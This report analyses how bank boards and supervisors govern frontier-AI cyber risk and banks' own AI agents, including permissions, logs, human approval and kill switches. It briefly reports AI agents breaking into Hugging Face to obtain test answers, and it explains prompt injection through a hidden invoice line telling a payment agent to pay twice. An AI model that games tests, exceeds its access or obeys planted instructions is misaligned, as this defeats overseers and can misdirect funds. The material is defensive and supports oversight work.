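A board sets the bank's risk appetite, the kinds and amounts of risk the bank has agreed to accept. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft published on 10 June, adds the narrower idea of risk tolerance, a limit on one specific risk. One example is the longest time a bank will let its payment service be down. The board also approves the budget, oversees the chief executive and answers to supervisors and shareholders when something goes badly wrong.

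Defence against AI-driven attacks needs decisions at board level. Fixing a flaw quickly may mean taking a payment service offline on a working day, which the head of security usually can't order alone. Replacing an old system takes years and competes for money with projects that bring in revenue. Few people below the board and the chief executive have the authority to decide, for the whole bank, whether reducing the risk of a break-in justifies the disruption and expense.

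Crisanto and colleagues found that governance was the first area where authorities' responses to frontier AI agreed. Authorities have stressed for some years that cyber risk is a strategic matter that boards should not leave to security teams. They now also expect good governance to shorten the time between noticing a threat and acting on it.

A bank's board can't meet quickly enough to act during an attack. According to figures from the security firm CrowdStrike, cited by Crisanto and colleagues, criminal intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move from the first system they entered to others on the same network. The board therefore has to decide beforehand who may shut down which service, and how much disruption that person may cause without asking anyone.

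### What the authorities ask for

In a joint statement issued on 15 May 2026, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury say they want boards and senior managers to have "sufficient understanding of frontier AI risks" to set the bank's direction and oversee its control functions, such as risk management. Spending and staffing should reflect the threat, including the greater exposure of systems that their makers no longer support. Banks should also consider whether they have appropriate insurance.

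The authorities state in a footnote that they intend only to bring together existing expectations, not to introduce new ones. The statement therefore relies on existing operational resilience rules for its authority. An examiner can't criticise a British board for breaching the statement, but can ask how a bank with old, unsupported systems plans to keep complying with those rules.

*Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026) places the main responsibility on each bank's management body. The letter, dated 7 July, is from Claudia Buch, chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, to the chief executives of the banks that the ECB supervises directly. Buch asks management bodies and senior managers to assess whether they have enough budget, staff, tools and capacity to make changes for faster patching, resilience testing and AI-enabled defence. Banks should replace or update old technology,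 or add controls where they can't replace it. They should also deal without delay with weaknesses that supervisors have already pointed out, and send the ECB an action plan.

Buch is also the most specific about risk appetite. She asks banks to review their frameworks and to add or update measures, thresholds and controls, including some that reflect more frequent patching. The review should cover the bank's own use of frontier models and its indirect exposure to them. She suggests that banks could also consider whether their policies for granting new loans still fit the risk. But she leaves the numbers to the banks, so one bank could allow two days for an urgent fix and another two weeks, and both would have complied with the letter.

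Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) focuses on what boards are told. According to Crisanto and colleagues, it expects boards and senior managers to receive timely information they can act on about how faster threats could affect the bank's ability to prevent, detect, respond to and recover from attacks. This requires more than telling directors that attacks are increasing, which gives them nothing to decide. They could act, for example, on a report that the bank now needs longer to restore a service than the board allows.

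The FSB's practices instead deal with how a financial firm adopts and controls its own AI. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not develop the June draft to address the risks of frontier models, although some of the practices would help. The final version of 15 October keeps the draft's structure of twelve practices. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the practices begin with the board and senior managers, who should align AI use with the firm's business model, strategy and risk appetite, and that firms should assign clear roles and responsibilities.

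In the FSB's June draft, the board and senior managers set boundaries for AI, which may include banning some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical business areas. They make sure the firm has suitable skills at every level, including the board. The board chooses what information it wants from managers so it can judge whether the firm's approach still works. It also reviews earlier decisions not to use AI.

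| Subject | FCA, Bank of England and Treasury | Buch, for the ECB | FSB, June draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat in view | Attacks from outside | Mainly attacks from outside | The firm's own AI |
| Board understanding | Sufficient to set direction and oversee controls | Training for all staff in proportion to risk; no separate test for directors | Suitable skills on the board, reviewed periodically |
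| Budgets | Spending and staffing should reflect the threat | Assess whether money, staff and tools are sufficient | Fund the skills, data and technology that AI adoption needs |
| Old technology | Take account of unsupported systems in investment decisions | Replace, update or add protection | No specific demand on boards |
| Escalation | No procedure | Clear roles and deadlines in the action plan | Risk appetite guides when staff must escalate |
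| Accountability | Boards and senior managers oversee control functions | Management body mainly responsible; bank fully accountable for outsourced technology | Board holds senior managers to account |

American supervisors ask for less in writing. The OCC's November framework, which covers banks' own AI, does not require a separate risk appetite for AI, according to the National Law Review. OCC examiners may still look at who sets the risk appetite, who is accountable for an AI system and whether suitable reports reach the board. A national bank can include its AI limits in its general risk appetite, as long as it can show an examiner where they are.

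In June the FSB described its practices as a menu. Better Markets, an American advocacy group, found the draft clear but objected that a menu leaves firms without a clear expectation to meet. The law firm Skadden, in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expects the practices to influence supervisors anyway, because they bring together what major regulators already ask for. Both could be right, since an examiner who needs a reference point may well use the FSB's list even though it doesn't specify how much is enough.

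### Why the FSB dropped "synthetic employees"

At the end of a list of ways to oversee generative AI and AI agents, a draft from the Financial Stability Board (FSB) suggested that as agents spread through a firm, the firm should adapt its human resources controls to treat them as "synthetic employees". The FSB published the draft in June, not in July as PYMNTS reported, so the idea lasted four months.

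Treating AI agents like staff probably appealed to supervisors because banks have long experience of controlling people who could do a lot of damage. A new payments clerk gets a personal login, access to only a few systems, a manager and a limit above which a colleague must also sign. The FSB recommended close equivalents for agents, such as individual identifiers, human approval for high-risk actions, a second authorisation for large transactions and a record of what each agent did.

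The October text warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB said it had strengthened its advice on agents because of comments on the draft, firms' growing interest in the technology and the distinct risks and controls involved. Neither CNA nor InfoCom reports why the FSB removed this phrase, but the new wording suggests that the FSB came to see the comparison as misleading.

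Controls designed for staff may not suit AI agents. They rely on people understanding the purpose of an instruction as well as its words. An employee who broke into another company to find the answers to a test, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, would know that it was cheating. These controls also rely on people's abilities changing slowly, so that checks made at hiring stay useful for a while. According to PYMNTS, the FSB now warns that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts.

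Agents also differ from employees in scale. The FSB had already pointed out in its draft that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal, any of which may contain an error, and that people can't watch every decision in real time once a firm runs many agents. A manager can supervise ten clerks by talking to them and checking samples of their work, but can't supervise agents that way if they do thousands of things an hour. An employee can also bear some of the blame for misconduct, while responsibility for an agent stays with the firm and its people, even where other software does most of the monitoring.

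The FSB now recommends clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, in place of the draft's comparison. It calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses. InfoCom adds that the right amount of oversight depends on how important, risky, autonomous, complex and explainable the system is. This gives the board a more definite job than the draft did. The board can leave the supervision of clerks to line managers, but it needs to agree on which actions no agent may take and which always need a person's approval. Personal identifiers and narrow access rights remain useful, whatever a bank calls its agents.

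### How often boards should discuss severe AI risks

None of the main texts sets an interval for board discussions, so none requires a quarterly one. The British authorities and the ECB give no frequency. In its June draft, the FSB wanted boards and senior managers to reassess their approach to AI "regularly" and their resources "periodically", and OSFI uses the word "timely". Crisanto and colleagues mention no quarterly duty for boards in any of the eleven jurisdictions they cover. Such a duty may still exist, because another supervisor may have published one or privately asked a particular bank for quarterly discussions.

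The speed of change is a reason to meet at least that often. Crisanto and colleagues cite an AISI estimate that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can reliably complete has lately doubled about every 4.7 months. If that continued, the tasks would become about 1.6 times as long between quarterly meetings and almost six times as long between annual ones. The estimate comes from tests, so the danger to a bank need not grow at the same rate. Still, a board that reviewed the subject only each March would have kept the same limits through the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GPT-6 Astra.

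A fixed schedule can also delay bad news, because managers may hold it until the next meeting. A board can prevent this by requiring a report within days of certain events, such as the breach of a limit. The regular meeting is then for checking whether the limits still make sense.

### An illustration: one quarterly board paper

The example below is invented, and no supervisor has prescribed its format or numbers. A medium-sized bank uses the same brand of remote access gateway as many other banks. Customers and staff use this software to reach the bank's systems from outside. The board has set a limit of 72 hours for installing an urgent patch on any system connected to the internet, and 24 hours for restoring a critical service.

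| Part of the paper | Content |
|---|---|
| Scenario | The gateway's maker releases a patch for a serious flaw, and attackers have a working exploit 24 hours later |
| Services affected | Corporate payments, online banking, remote access for staff |
| Measured time to patch | 96 hours in the bank's most recent urgent case: 14 to find the affected servers, 50 to test the patch, 26 to wait for a maintenance slot, 6 to install it |
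| Measured time to restore | 18 hours for corporate payments, in an exercise that restored no other service |
| Limit breached | The patching limit of 72 hours, by 24 hours |
| Decision required | Whether to accept the delay, shorten it at the risk of more outages, or pay for faster testing |
| Owner | The chief operating officer |

The bank breaches its 72-hour limit by taking 96 hours, but the limit itself is also too loose. If attackers need 24 hours, the bank is exposed for 72 hours, and it would still be exposed for 48 if it met the limit. The board probably chose the limit when exploits took weeks to appear, and only comparing it with the attackers' time shows that it is now too long.

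Managers propose two improvements. The first is to stop waiting for a maintenance slot and cut testing to 20 hours, which would reduce the total to 40 hours and the exposure to 16. The bank could start this at once, but a hastily tested patch is more likely to break something. The second is to spend €6 million on an automatic inventory of the bank's servers and a second test system. After nine months, finding the servers would take 2 hours and testing 12. With installation, the total would be 20 hours, so the bank would finish before the attackers in this scenario.

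The board approves both measures. It lowers the limit to 48 hours now and to 24 hours once the new equipment works. It also accepts up to four hours of outage for each urgent patch, because managers would otherwise break one limit whenever they tried to meet the other. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the Institute of International Finance, an industry association, also argues that banks need more tolerance for planned downtime and should treat it as a sign of responsible security. Until the new equipment works, the head of security may restrict access to the gateway without asking first during the 16 hours of exposure that remain.

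The chief operating officer is responsible for the decision because that officer controls testing and waiting, which account for 76 of the 96 hours. The head of security can report the delay but can't remove it. The chief risk officer checks the measurements independently. The board will see new measurements at its next quarterly meeting, or within two days if another urgent patch takes longer than 48 hours.

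The directors compare two times, choose between two kinds of disruption, spend some money and name a person. They can do this without knowing how the flaw works. They never choose which server to patch first or which test to skip.

### Where the mechanism can fail

Directors may know too little to question what they see. The British authorities do not define "sufficient understanding", and the training that boards receive may not provide it. The FSB describes financial groups whose directors and senior managers took master classes, developed with universities and management consultants, to build a "transformative mindset" for adopting AI. These classes may help a board that wants to change the business, but they will not necessarily help a director to ask why testing a patch takes 50 hours. Appointing a security specialist to the board may be more useful, though the other directors might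 then leave the subject to that person.

An accurate report can also give a board false reassurance. Suppose a bank installed 1,000 patches in a quarter, 980 of them on time. The board sees a success rate of 98%. But if only 25 of the patches fixed serious flaws in systems connected to the internet, and 15 of those were late, the rate for the most important patches was 40%. The restoration test in the board paper has a similar weakness. Staff restored corporate payments in 18 hours, well within the limit. If the same staff then needed another 15 hours to restore online banking, its customers would wait 33 hours, even though each service would pass if tested separately.

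A board can protect itself by choosing its own measures, as the FSB's draft recommends, and by having someone other than the responsible managers check them. Banks usually have three lines of defence: the business units that take a risk, an independent risk function, and an independent assurance function such as internal audit. The FSB wants the people who check AI to be separate from those who develop it and skilled enough to challenge them. Such people are hard to get because development teams often want them too. Some firms in the FSB's case studies also said they found it difficult to choose suitable measures, particularly of the value that AI brings.

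The line between overseeing a bank and managing it adds to the difficulty. The FSB's draft mostly assigns tasks to "the board and senior management" together. It explains in a footnote that boards in some countries only supervise the executives, while boards in others also set the general framework for running the firm. The joint wording can therefore work internationally, but it doesn't tell a bank which of the two has to act. The ECB's letter is similarly ambiguous because Buch addresses it to the chief executive but places responsibility on the management body.

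Directors can be too removed from patching and only receive reports, or so involved that they may end up approving individual patches, which slows the work and leaves nobody detached enough to judge it. Under older FSB guidance on cyber incidents, which Crisanto and colleagues summarise, the board sets achievable objectives for response and recovery and assesses whether the bank meets them, while senior managers put the policies, procedures and controls in place. The same division of work would work for patching.

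These texts offer little evidence that any of this makes banks safer. The British authorities and the ECB cite no study showing that a knowledgeable board, or more frequent reporting, leads to fewer or shorter incidents. Crisanto and colleagues describe what supervisors expect of boards but don't measure the effect, and the FSB's case studies of board training report what firms did but not how their security changed. According to Verizon's figures, organisations fully fixed a smaller share of critical vulnerabilities in 2025 than the year before, even though authorities had been telling boards for years to treat cyber risk as strategic. This is only weak evidence against the value of well-informed boards, since the figures are not specific to banks and don't separate organisations with such boards from others.

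A study of whether better-informed boards improve bank security would have to account for several sources of bias. Banks often appoint security experts after an attack, which can make expertise look harmful. A board that asks more questions may also uncover more incidents. Large banks tend to have both better-informed boards and bigger security teams, so the effects of each are hard to separate. Severe incidents are too rare to compare reliably, so the time a bank takes to patch vulnerabilities and restore systems would be a better measure. A supervisor with enough banks, such as the ECB, could introduce quarterly board papers at some banks a few months before others of similar size, then compare how these times change.

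## How supervisors check banks' preparations

Supervisors still have to check whether a bank has done the work after its board has set limits and approved budgets. The ECB asked every bank it supervises directly for a written plan by a fixed date. In the United States, examiners questioned banks for about five months before the OCC gave its examiners a framework for assessing the answers. The ECB mainly asks how banks will withstand outside attacks, while the American agencies mostly ask how banks control their own AI.

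### The ECB's action plans

The ECB met banks in spring 2026 to hear their views, according to CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. The ECB's letter of 7 July gave them until 31 October to submit an action plan. The request also covers the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman, Citi and Morgan Stanley, as Pape (2026) notes in *ECB tells banks*, and American regulators may eventually make similar demands.

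Buch asks for concrete measures in each plan, with resources, responsibilities and a timetable. The plan has to cover six areas.

| Area | Horizon | Actions the ECB suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed systems | Short term | List all technology, including suppliers' and open-source software; reduce and monitor whatever faces the internet |
| Vulnerabilities and patches | Short term | Scan the most important systems first; prepare staff, emergency procedures and supplier contracts for more frequent patching |
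| Monitoring | Short term | Watch access logs and network traffic for signs of intrusion |
| Governance, funding, training and suppliers | Short term | Check budgets and staffing; find out whether suppliers can patch faster |
| Layered defence and modern infrastructure | Longer term | Assume that intruders will get past the outer defences; divide networks into segments; replace old systems |
| Recovery and information sharing | Longer term | Rehearse fast, high-volume attacks; exchange threat information through trusted channels |

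The letter offers these actions only "for consideration", so banks don't have to adopt them.

Each plan goes to the bank's joint supervisory team, a group of ECB and national supervisors responsible for that bank. The team discusses the plan with the bank and monitors its progress. The ECB also compares all the plans, in what it calls a horizontal analysis, to look for trends, common difficulties and areas for improvement. It will share its conclusions with the banks.

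To free staff for this work, the ECB moved the deadline for its annual IT Risk Questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. It may also adjust inspections and postpone some corrections required by earlier reviews, but only if they are unrelated to the six areas and need the same technology-risk staff. Postponing the questionnaire is sensible if the people who fill it in also fix flaws, but the ECB then has to compare banks' plans without new answers from every bank to the same questions.

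The Bank of England chose a softer approach. CNA reported that its governor, Andrew Bailey, called the ECB's warning "sensible" but said the Bank's work was "not about issuing edicts". He preferred to bring people together to share what they know about vulnerabilities, and the Bank had set no public deadline.

### What the plans showed, and what happens to a poor one

The ECB was still assessing the plans on 9 November, according to its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for a meeting with the euro area's finance ministers. Press accounts of its annual review of banks, published ten days later, include no findings from the plans. The nearest thing to an early result is an anonymous remark from October. A person familiar with supervisors' thinking told Anand and colleagues that the ECB's banks also had to map where they and their suppliers use AI, and make sure they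 could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. The person said significant gaps remained at some firms.

The annual review gives a broader picture, though it came out only 19 days after the deadline and can hardly reflect the plans. Of the 108 banks it covers, 92% had deficiencies in cybersecurity, supplier management and technology controls (Bentzien, 2026, *EZB*). Technology risk was again among the categories with the weakest scores, and nearly three-quarters of lenders received poor supervisory scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). Weaknesses are therefore common, but these figures don't show how serious they are. The 92% presumably includes banks with small gaps in their controls as well as banks that an attacker could easily disable.

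In 2026 the ECB imposed new qualitative measures on 78 banks, requiring them to correct weaknesses. The number of measures fell by about half from the year before. Only 12% concerned operational risk, compared with 33% for credit risk and 24% for internal governance, according to trend's *EZB*. That share is surprisingly low for an area with such weak scores. Many banks may already have older technology findings to deal with, which Buch told them by letter to do without delay. The ECB may also be demanding less than its own scores would justify. The published figures don't show whether either explanation is right.

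The letter specifies no penalty for a poor plan. InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026) reports that the ECB has not scheduled any sanctions, but can use the plans to compare banks and intervene where it finds shortcomings. A bank with a poor plan will therefore probably first face a difficult conversation with its joint supervisory team. After that, the ECB follows its general practice, which Buch described in November in Reuters' *EZB* (2026), of following up more intensively on more serious shortcomings. The ECB takes enforcement action if a bank leaves serious and persistent weaknesses uncorrected.

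If a plan reveals that a bank has no complete list of its systems, the ECB can order the bank to produce one without arguing that the plan was inadequate, because DORA already requires such a list. Vague promises to patch faster are harder to act on because DORA doesn't set a number of hours for installing a patch. A bank might therefore be tempted to describe its ambitions at length and its gaps briefly. Supervisors can limit this by comparing the plan with what they found in earlier inspections.

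### The American questions, June to October

In June, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks in routine examinations to map their AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. According to three unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by The Standard, examiners also asked how banks protect client data, what would happen if a system failed, whether the bank could leave a supplier after a security breach, and who had the authority to intervene when an AI system misbehaved. One source said AI came up in every bank examination.

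By October the questions dealt more directly with frontier AI. Anand and colleagues reported that the three federal agencies were asking banks whether they use models developed in China, whether AI agents help them identify and respond to cyber threats, and whether they can audit an agent's decisions. The agencies asked large, medium-sized and smaller banks, in writing and in conversation. In both months, sources stressed that regulators were gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do.

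During these months, examiners had little written guidance of their own on generative AI and AI agents. The April interagency guidance excluded both, and the bulletin announcing it, OCC (2026), also withdrew the model risk booklet from the Comptroller's Handbook, the OCC's manual for examiners.

### The OCC framework

The framework of 4 November gives OCC examiners a common structure. It creates no new requirements, and Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Its 16 components cover subjects such as privacy, cybersecurity, testing and internal audit, and the OCC groups them under six pillars.

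| Pillar | What an examiner considers |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do, who may use it and which data it can reach |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong, and whether the bank can reverse it |
| Control | Which safeguards prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can detect, contain and recover from a failure while critical work continues |
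| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work, such as tests, audits and independent reviews |

The framework also sorts uses of AI into four illustrative tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that Tier 4 carries the least risk, because a person controls the system and it exposes no customer or financial data. Tier 1 is the most critical, and its systems have significant autonomy and can affect customers or the bank's finances. The OCC doesn't prescribe a formula for choosing a tier or a fixed set of controls for each one. The tiers mainly help examiners decide which uses of AI to examine most closely.

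The OCC illustrates this by comparing a drafting assistant with a simple payment agent. Suppose the assistant uses an advanced language model to write first drafts of internal memos. It has no access to customer files, and an employee edits every draft. The payment agent follows a few fixed rules. If an invoice matches an order, the agent pays the supplier from the bank's account without human approval.

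| Factor | Drafting assistant | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Worst likely error | A false statement in a memo | Money sent to the wrong account |
| Can the bank reverse it? | Yes, by correcting the draft | Perhaps not, once the recipient has moved the money |
| Autonomy | None; an employee decides what to use | High |
| Access to sensitive data | None | Invoices and account details |
| Ease of explanation | Low | High, because the rules are fixed |
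| Probable tier | 4 | 1 |

The agent is easier to explain and far less sophisticated, but it belongs in the higher-risk tier because it can move money. Either system's tier could change even if the technology stayed the same. The drafting assistant would no longer fit Tier 4 if employees started pasting customer complaints into it, and the agent might move to a lower-risk tier if a person had to approve every payment, because it would have much less autonomy. The bank's description of a system may be out of date, so an examiner has to check how staff use it.

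### The limits on a bank's own AI agents

Much of what examiners ask about agents concerns four kinds of limit: permissions, logs, human approval and a way to shut the agent down.

Permissions determine how much damage an agent can do. The OCC points to least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. The payment agent could pay existing suppliers, for example, but not change their account numbers or add new suppliers. A cap on each payment doesn't limit the total loss, because an agent can make many payments quickly. With a cap of $5,000, an agent that made 1,000 wrong payments in an hour would send out $5 million. If the bank also limited it to 20 payments an hour, it would send out at most $100,000.

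Permissions don't help when someone tricks an agent into misusing access it has been given. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a line in an invoice telling it to pay twice. An agent that only follows set rules would ignore the line, but one based on a language model might obey, and its permissions would allow the second payment. Language models can also connect information from different systems, so blocking access to a file may not stop a model from inferring what the file contains. American examiners have therefore asked whether an AI tool can infer data that it has no permission to see.

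Logs do little to prevent an error, but they let the bank find out what happened, correct it and compensate customers. National Law Review advises banks to keep enough evidence to reconstruct important actions, including the information the agent received, the tools it used, and any approvals. Logs are of little use if nobody reads them until the quarterly audit, or if the agent can alter them. The OCC mentions that logs also create a risk because they can contain sensitive information. For example, an intruder could find customers' and suppliers' details in a complete record of the payment agent's work, as well as in the bank's other systems.

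Human approval can stop a single error from becoming an irreversible action. The OCC distinguishes between a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, and a human on the loop, who watches an agent work independently and can step in. Both need enough time, knowledge and authority to stop an action. An employee who must approve 400 payments in an eight-hour day has at most 72 seconds for each, and will probably start approving them by habit. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports that the OCC warns against such nominal approval. A human on the loop may not be able to react before a fast agent has finished.

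A kill switch shuts an agent down so that an error can't continue. A circuit breaker does the same automatically, for example when payments in an hour exceed a set total. Neither recovers money already sent. Both also fail if the problem goes unnoticed, and according to the framework, a system can run normally in a technical sense while doing the wrong things. A monitor that checks only whether a payment agent is running would report no fault while the agent paid the wrong people.

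The bank must also be able to work without the agent. Staff might take over payments for a day. An agent that defends the network is harder to switch off, because an attacker may already be inside, and a false alarm about the agent could be part of the attack. Banks need a tested fallback for this case, and the person authorized to switch off the agent has to be reachable at night.

All four limits are harder to apply when the agent belongs to a supplier. The logs and the switch may be controlled by the supplier, or by an AI company that the supplier uses and that has no contract with the bank. The OCC still holds the bank accountable. Its framework highlights whether contracts give the bank enough rights to monitor, restrict or end the use of such systems, and whether the supplier must announce important changes in advance. A small bank may struggle to negotiate these terms.

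### Whether the checks measure resilience

An action plan is evidence of what a bank intends to do. In its letter, the ECB asks banks for measures, funding and dates, but does not ask how long they took to install their last ten urgent patches. Supervisors can use the horizontal analysis to identify subjects the banks neglected, but they will struggle to rank the banks by how well they would withstand an attack.

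The plans are still useful. A bank can't protect a system it doesn't know it has, so even a list of systems is an improvement. The joint supervisory team can also check later whether a bank met the date it promised. The ECB could measure resilience by using the postponed questionnaire to collect patching and restoration times from every bank in February, and checking a sample through inspections.

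The OCC's assurance pillar comes closer to measurement, because it directs examiners to evidence such as red-team tests, in which specialists attack a system with the bank's permission. Steptoe notes that, under the framework, validating a system once may not be enough if it changes with updates, new prompts or a supplier's modifications. But the OCC doesn't prescribe a particular test, and an examiner could still be satisfied with a well-written report.

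An examiner would learn more from a short demonstration than from a bank's documents. Staff could shut down the bank's AI payment agent while the examiner timed them, then reconstruct ten payments from the logs. The bank could also insert a few deliberately wrong payments in a test environment and count how many its reviewers caught. These tests would be difficult to fake, and the examiner wouldn't need to understand the model. Until supervisors collect such results, their checks will mostly show how well banks have planned and documented their defences.

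### Supervisors' own skills

If all of the roughly 110 banks cover six areas, the ECB's teams have to judge about 660 sets of proposals before any testing. Many of the proposals are technical, and the teams have to recognise when a plausible one would not work.

Supervisors know they have to learn more about AI. According to the June sources, AI was advancing far faster than regulators usually learn and write rules. The ECB's priorities for 2026–28, as summarised by the law firm A&L Goodbody, included workshops with selected banks to improve supervisors' understanding of generative AI. This is a practical way to learn, but supervisors who learn mainly from banks may also pick up the banks' blind spots. The OCC added a glossary to its framework so that examiners, compliance officers and engineers would use the same terms, which suggests that they often use different ones.

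Supervisors also use AI. FedScoop's *The Comptroller of the Currency looks to level up its generative AI* reported in December 2024 that the OCC was about to introduce a chat tool, had several prototypes for analysing documents, and was looking for contractors to review and improve its systems. Such tools could help staff read action plans or compare findings across banks. Supervisors cautioned in Central Banking's *AI ‘toys’ must be properly embedded, supervisors say* (November 2026) that they need strong data and governance as well as agility. Using a chat tool does little to prepare staff to judge whether a bank can control an agent that makes payments. Supervisors need people who have built or attacked such systems for that work, but banks and AI companies want to hire them too.

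### The load on small banks

Small American banks are receiving questions about AI while their supervisor, the OCC, is trying to reduce the demands it makes of them. Since January 2026, the OCC has not required its examiners to carry out certain checks at community banks that go beyond what the law requires. Examiners are to concentrate on capital, liquidity, earnings and credit, and to rely on quarterly monitoring and the banks' own reports between visits, according to Mondaq's *OCC Announces Guidance Reducing Compliance Scope For Community Banks*. The OCC has also confirmed that community banks do not have to validate their models every year, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*.

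These changes save small banks work, but they may also make examiners less likely to notice a badly controlled agent. Technology isn't on the list of financial risks that examiners should concentrate on, and a bank's own report won't include a weakness the bank has overlooked. Small banks also tend to buy their AI from suppliers, so they have to pass on many of an examiner's questions. A supplier may have to answer the same question separately for each bank that uses its product. State-chartered banks may face different questions, because the Conference of State Bank Supervisors issued its own AI examination framework in September.

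In the euro area, the ECB's letter applies only to the larger banks it supervises directly. Mondaq's *ECB Requires Significant Institutions To Address AI-enabled Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) expects national supervisors such as Germany's BaFin to make similar demands of smaller banks. Covering six areas and providing a full timetable would be a heavy task for a bank with three technology staff. Listing its exposed systems and how long it took to patch them would be less work for such a bank, and its supervisor would probably learn more from the answer.

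### The weight of an examiner's question

A bank breaks no rule by giving an examiner an unsatisfactory answer about a kill switch, but the examiner also writes the examination findings and will return. Jones Day expects that examiners may refer to the OCC framework in upcoming examinations. To criticise a bank formally, an examiner would have to link the weakness to an existing duty, such as the general duty to operate safely and soundly. That duty is broad enough to cover an AI agent that can empty an account, but it is much less clear whether it covers a reviewer who has 72 seconds for each payment.

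A bank can challenge some of an examiner's conclusions. In February 2026 the OCC proposed new procedures for appeals against "material supervisory determinations", under which an appeals board would apply a de novo standard, considering the matter afresh instead of deferring to the examiner (OCC, 2026). A question is presumably not a determination, so a bank could not appeal against having to answer it. If an examiner based a formal finding on the answer, however, the board would have no AI rule to apply, and the examiner would need concrete evidence that the agent was unsafe. The results of a shutdown test would be much better evidence than a missing document.

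## How the risk is priced

Examiners visit a bank only from time to time. If weak defences made its capital or insurance more expensive, its managers would also have a reason to improve those defences between visits.

Frontier AI risk could affect four prices: bank capital, cyber insurance, loan terms and the market valuations of AI companies. Capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, usually costs more than borrowed money, so a bank that must hold more of it pays more for its funding. AI has clearly moved only market valuations, which mainly reflect the profits investors hope for rather than the damage attacks might do.

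| Price | Who sets it | What information enters | Effect of frontier AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Legislators and supervisors | Size of the business; past losses in some countries; the supervisor's view of the bank | No change to the formula and no announced add-on |
| Cyber insurance | Insurers and reinsurers | Past claims, the customer's security, the number of customers one attack could affect | Hard to separate from the effect of competition |
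| Loan terms | Banks | The borrower's accounts, collateral and industry | A suggestion from the ECB, but no requirement |
| Market valuations | Investors | Expected profits, interest rates and debt | Large gains for some chipmakers, sharp falls for some software companies |

### The capital formula

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events such as a cyberattack. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* sets out how much capital a bank must hold against it. (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets, the total from which supervisors calculate minimum capital.) The requirement is the product of two numbers:

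Capital requirement = business indicator component × internal loss multiplier

The business indicator measures the size of a bank's business, using three-year averages of items in its accounts such as interest and fees. The component is 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. A bank with an indicator of €10 billion has a component of €1.47 billion, made up of €120 million on the first billion and €1.35 billion on the other nine.

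The multiplier adjusts this figure for the bank's own history. The bank multiplies its average yearly operational losses over the past ten years by 15 to get its loss component, then calculates:

Internal loss multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (loss component ÷ business indicator component)^0.8)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. The multiplier is one when the two components are equal and rises above one when past losses are high for the size of the business.

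Suppose the bank has lost €100 million a year on average, and then an attack costs it €500 million on top of its usual losses. Its losses over ten years rise from €1 billion to €1.5 billion, so the average rises to €150 million.

| Situation | Average yearly loss | Loss component | Multiplier | Capital requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | €100m | €1.50bn | 1.006 | €1.48bn |
| After one €500m loss | €150m | €2.25bn | 1.139 | €1.67bn |
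| After one €500m loss, with €200m repaid by an insurer | €130m | €1.95bn | 1.089 | €1.60bn |
| After two €500m losses | €200m | €3.00bn | 1.249 | €1.84bn |

The attack raises the requirement by about €196 million, but a second attack of the same size adds only about €162 million. After ten years, the loss drops out of the average and the requirement falls.

A bank's capital requirement rises only after an attack has caused a loss. Before then, a bank that takes a month to install an urgent patch needs no more capital than one that takes a day, if their accounts and past losses are the same. The ten-year average also consists mostly of losses from before Mythos Preview.

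The formula also leaves out most harm to others. Customers' losses count only if the bank compensates them, and losses that a supplier pays for are excluded. The Basel Committee's loss categories include damage from hacking, theft of information and system failures, but none identifies attacks that used AI. The Committee suggests that banks could flag climate-related losses in their databases. They could flag AI-driven attacks the same way, though investigators can't always tell what tools an intruder used.

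### Where past losses do not count

In many places even a large loss would not raise the requirement. The Basel Committee lets national supervisors set the multiplier at one for all banks, and it is normally one for any bank with a business indicator of €1 billion or less. The *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* from ORX, an association of financial firms that collects data on operational losses, shows that the European Union and Australia leave out past losses. Britain will do so from 1 January 2027. Under such rules, the bank in the example would need €1.47 billion both before and after the attack. Canada, Switzerland and Singapore count past losses, with exceptions for some smaller banks in Canada and Singapore. India has issued similar rules but had not set a starting date when ORX compiled its entry.

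The American agencies proposed new capital rules in March 2026. The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-9* (2026) describes an operational-risk requirement based on business volume. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), this requirement would apply to the largest banks and would equal the business indicator component, with no multiplier for past losses. The rules are not yet final, but EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported on 1 December that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise them.

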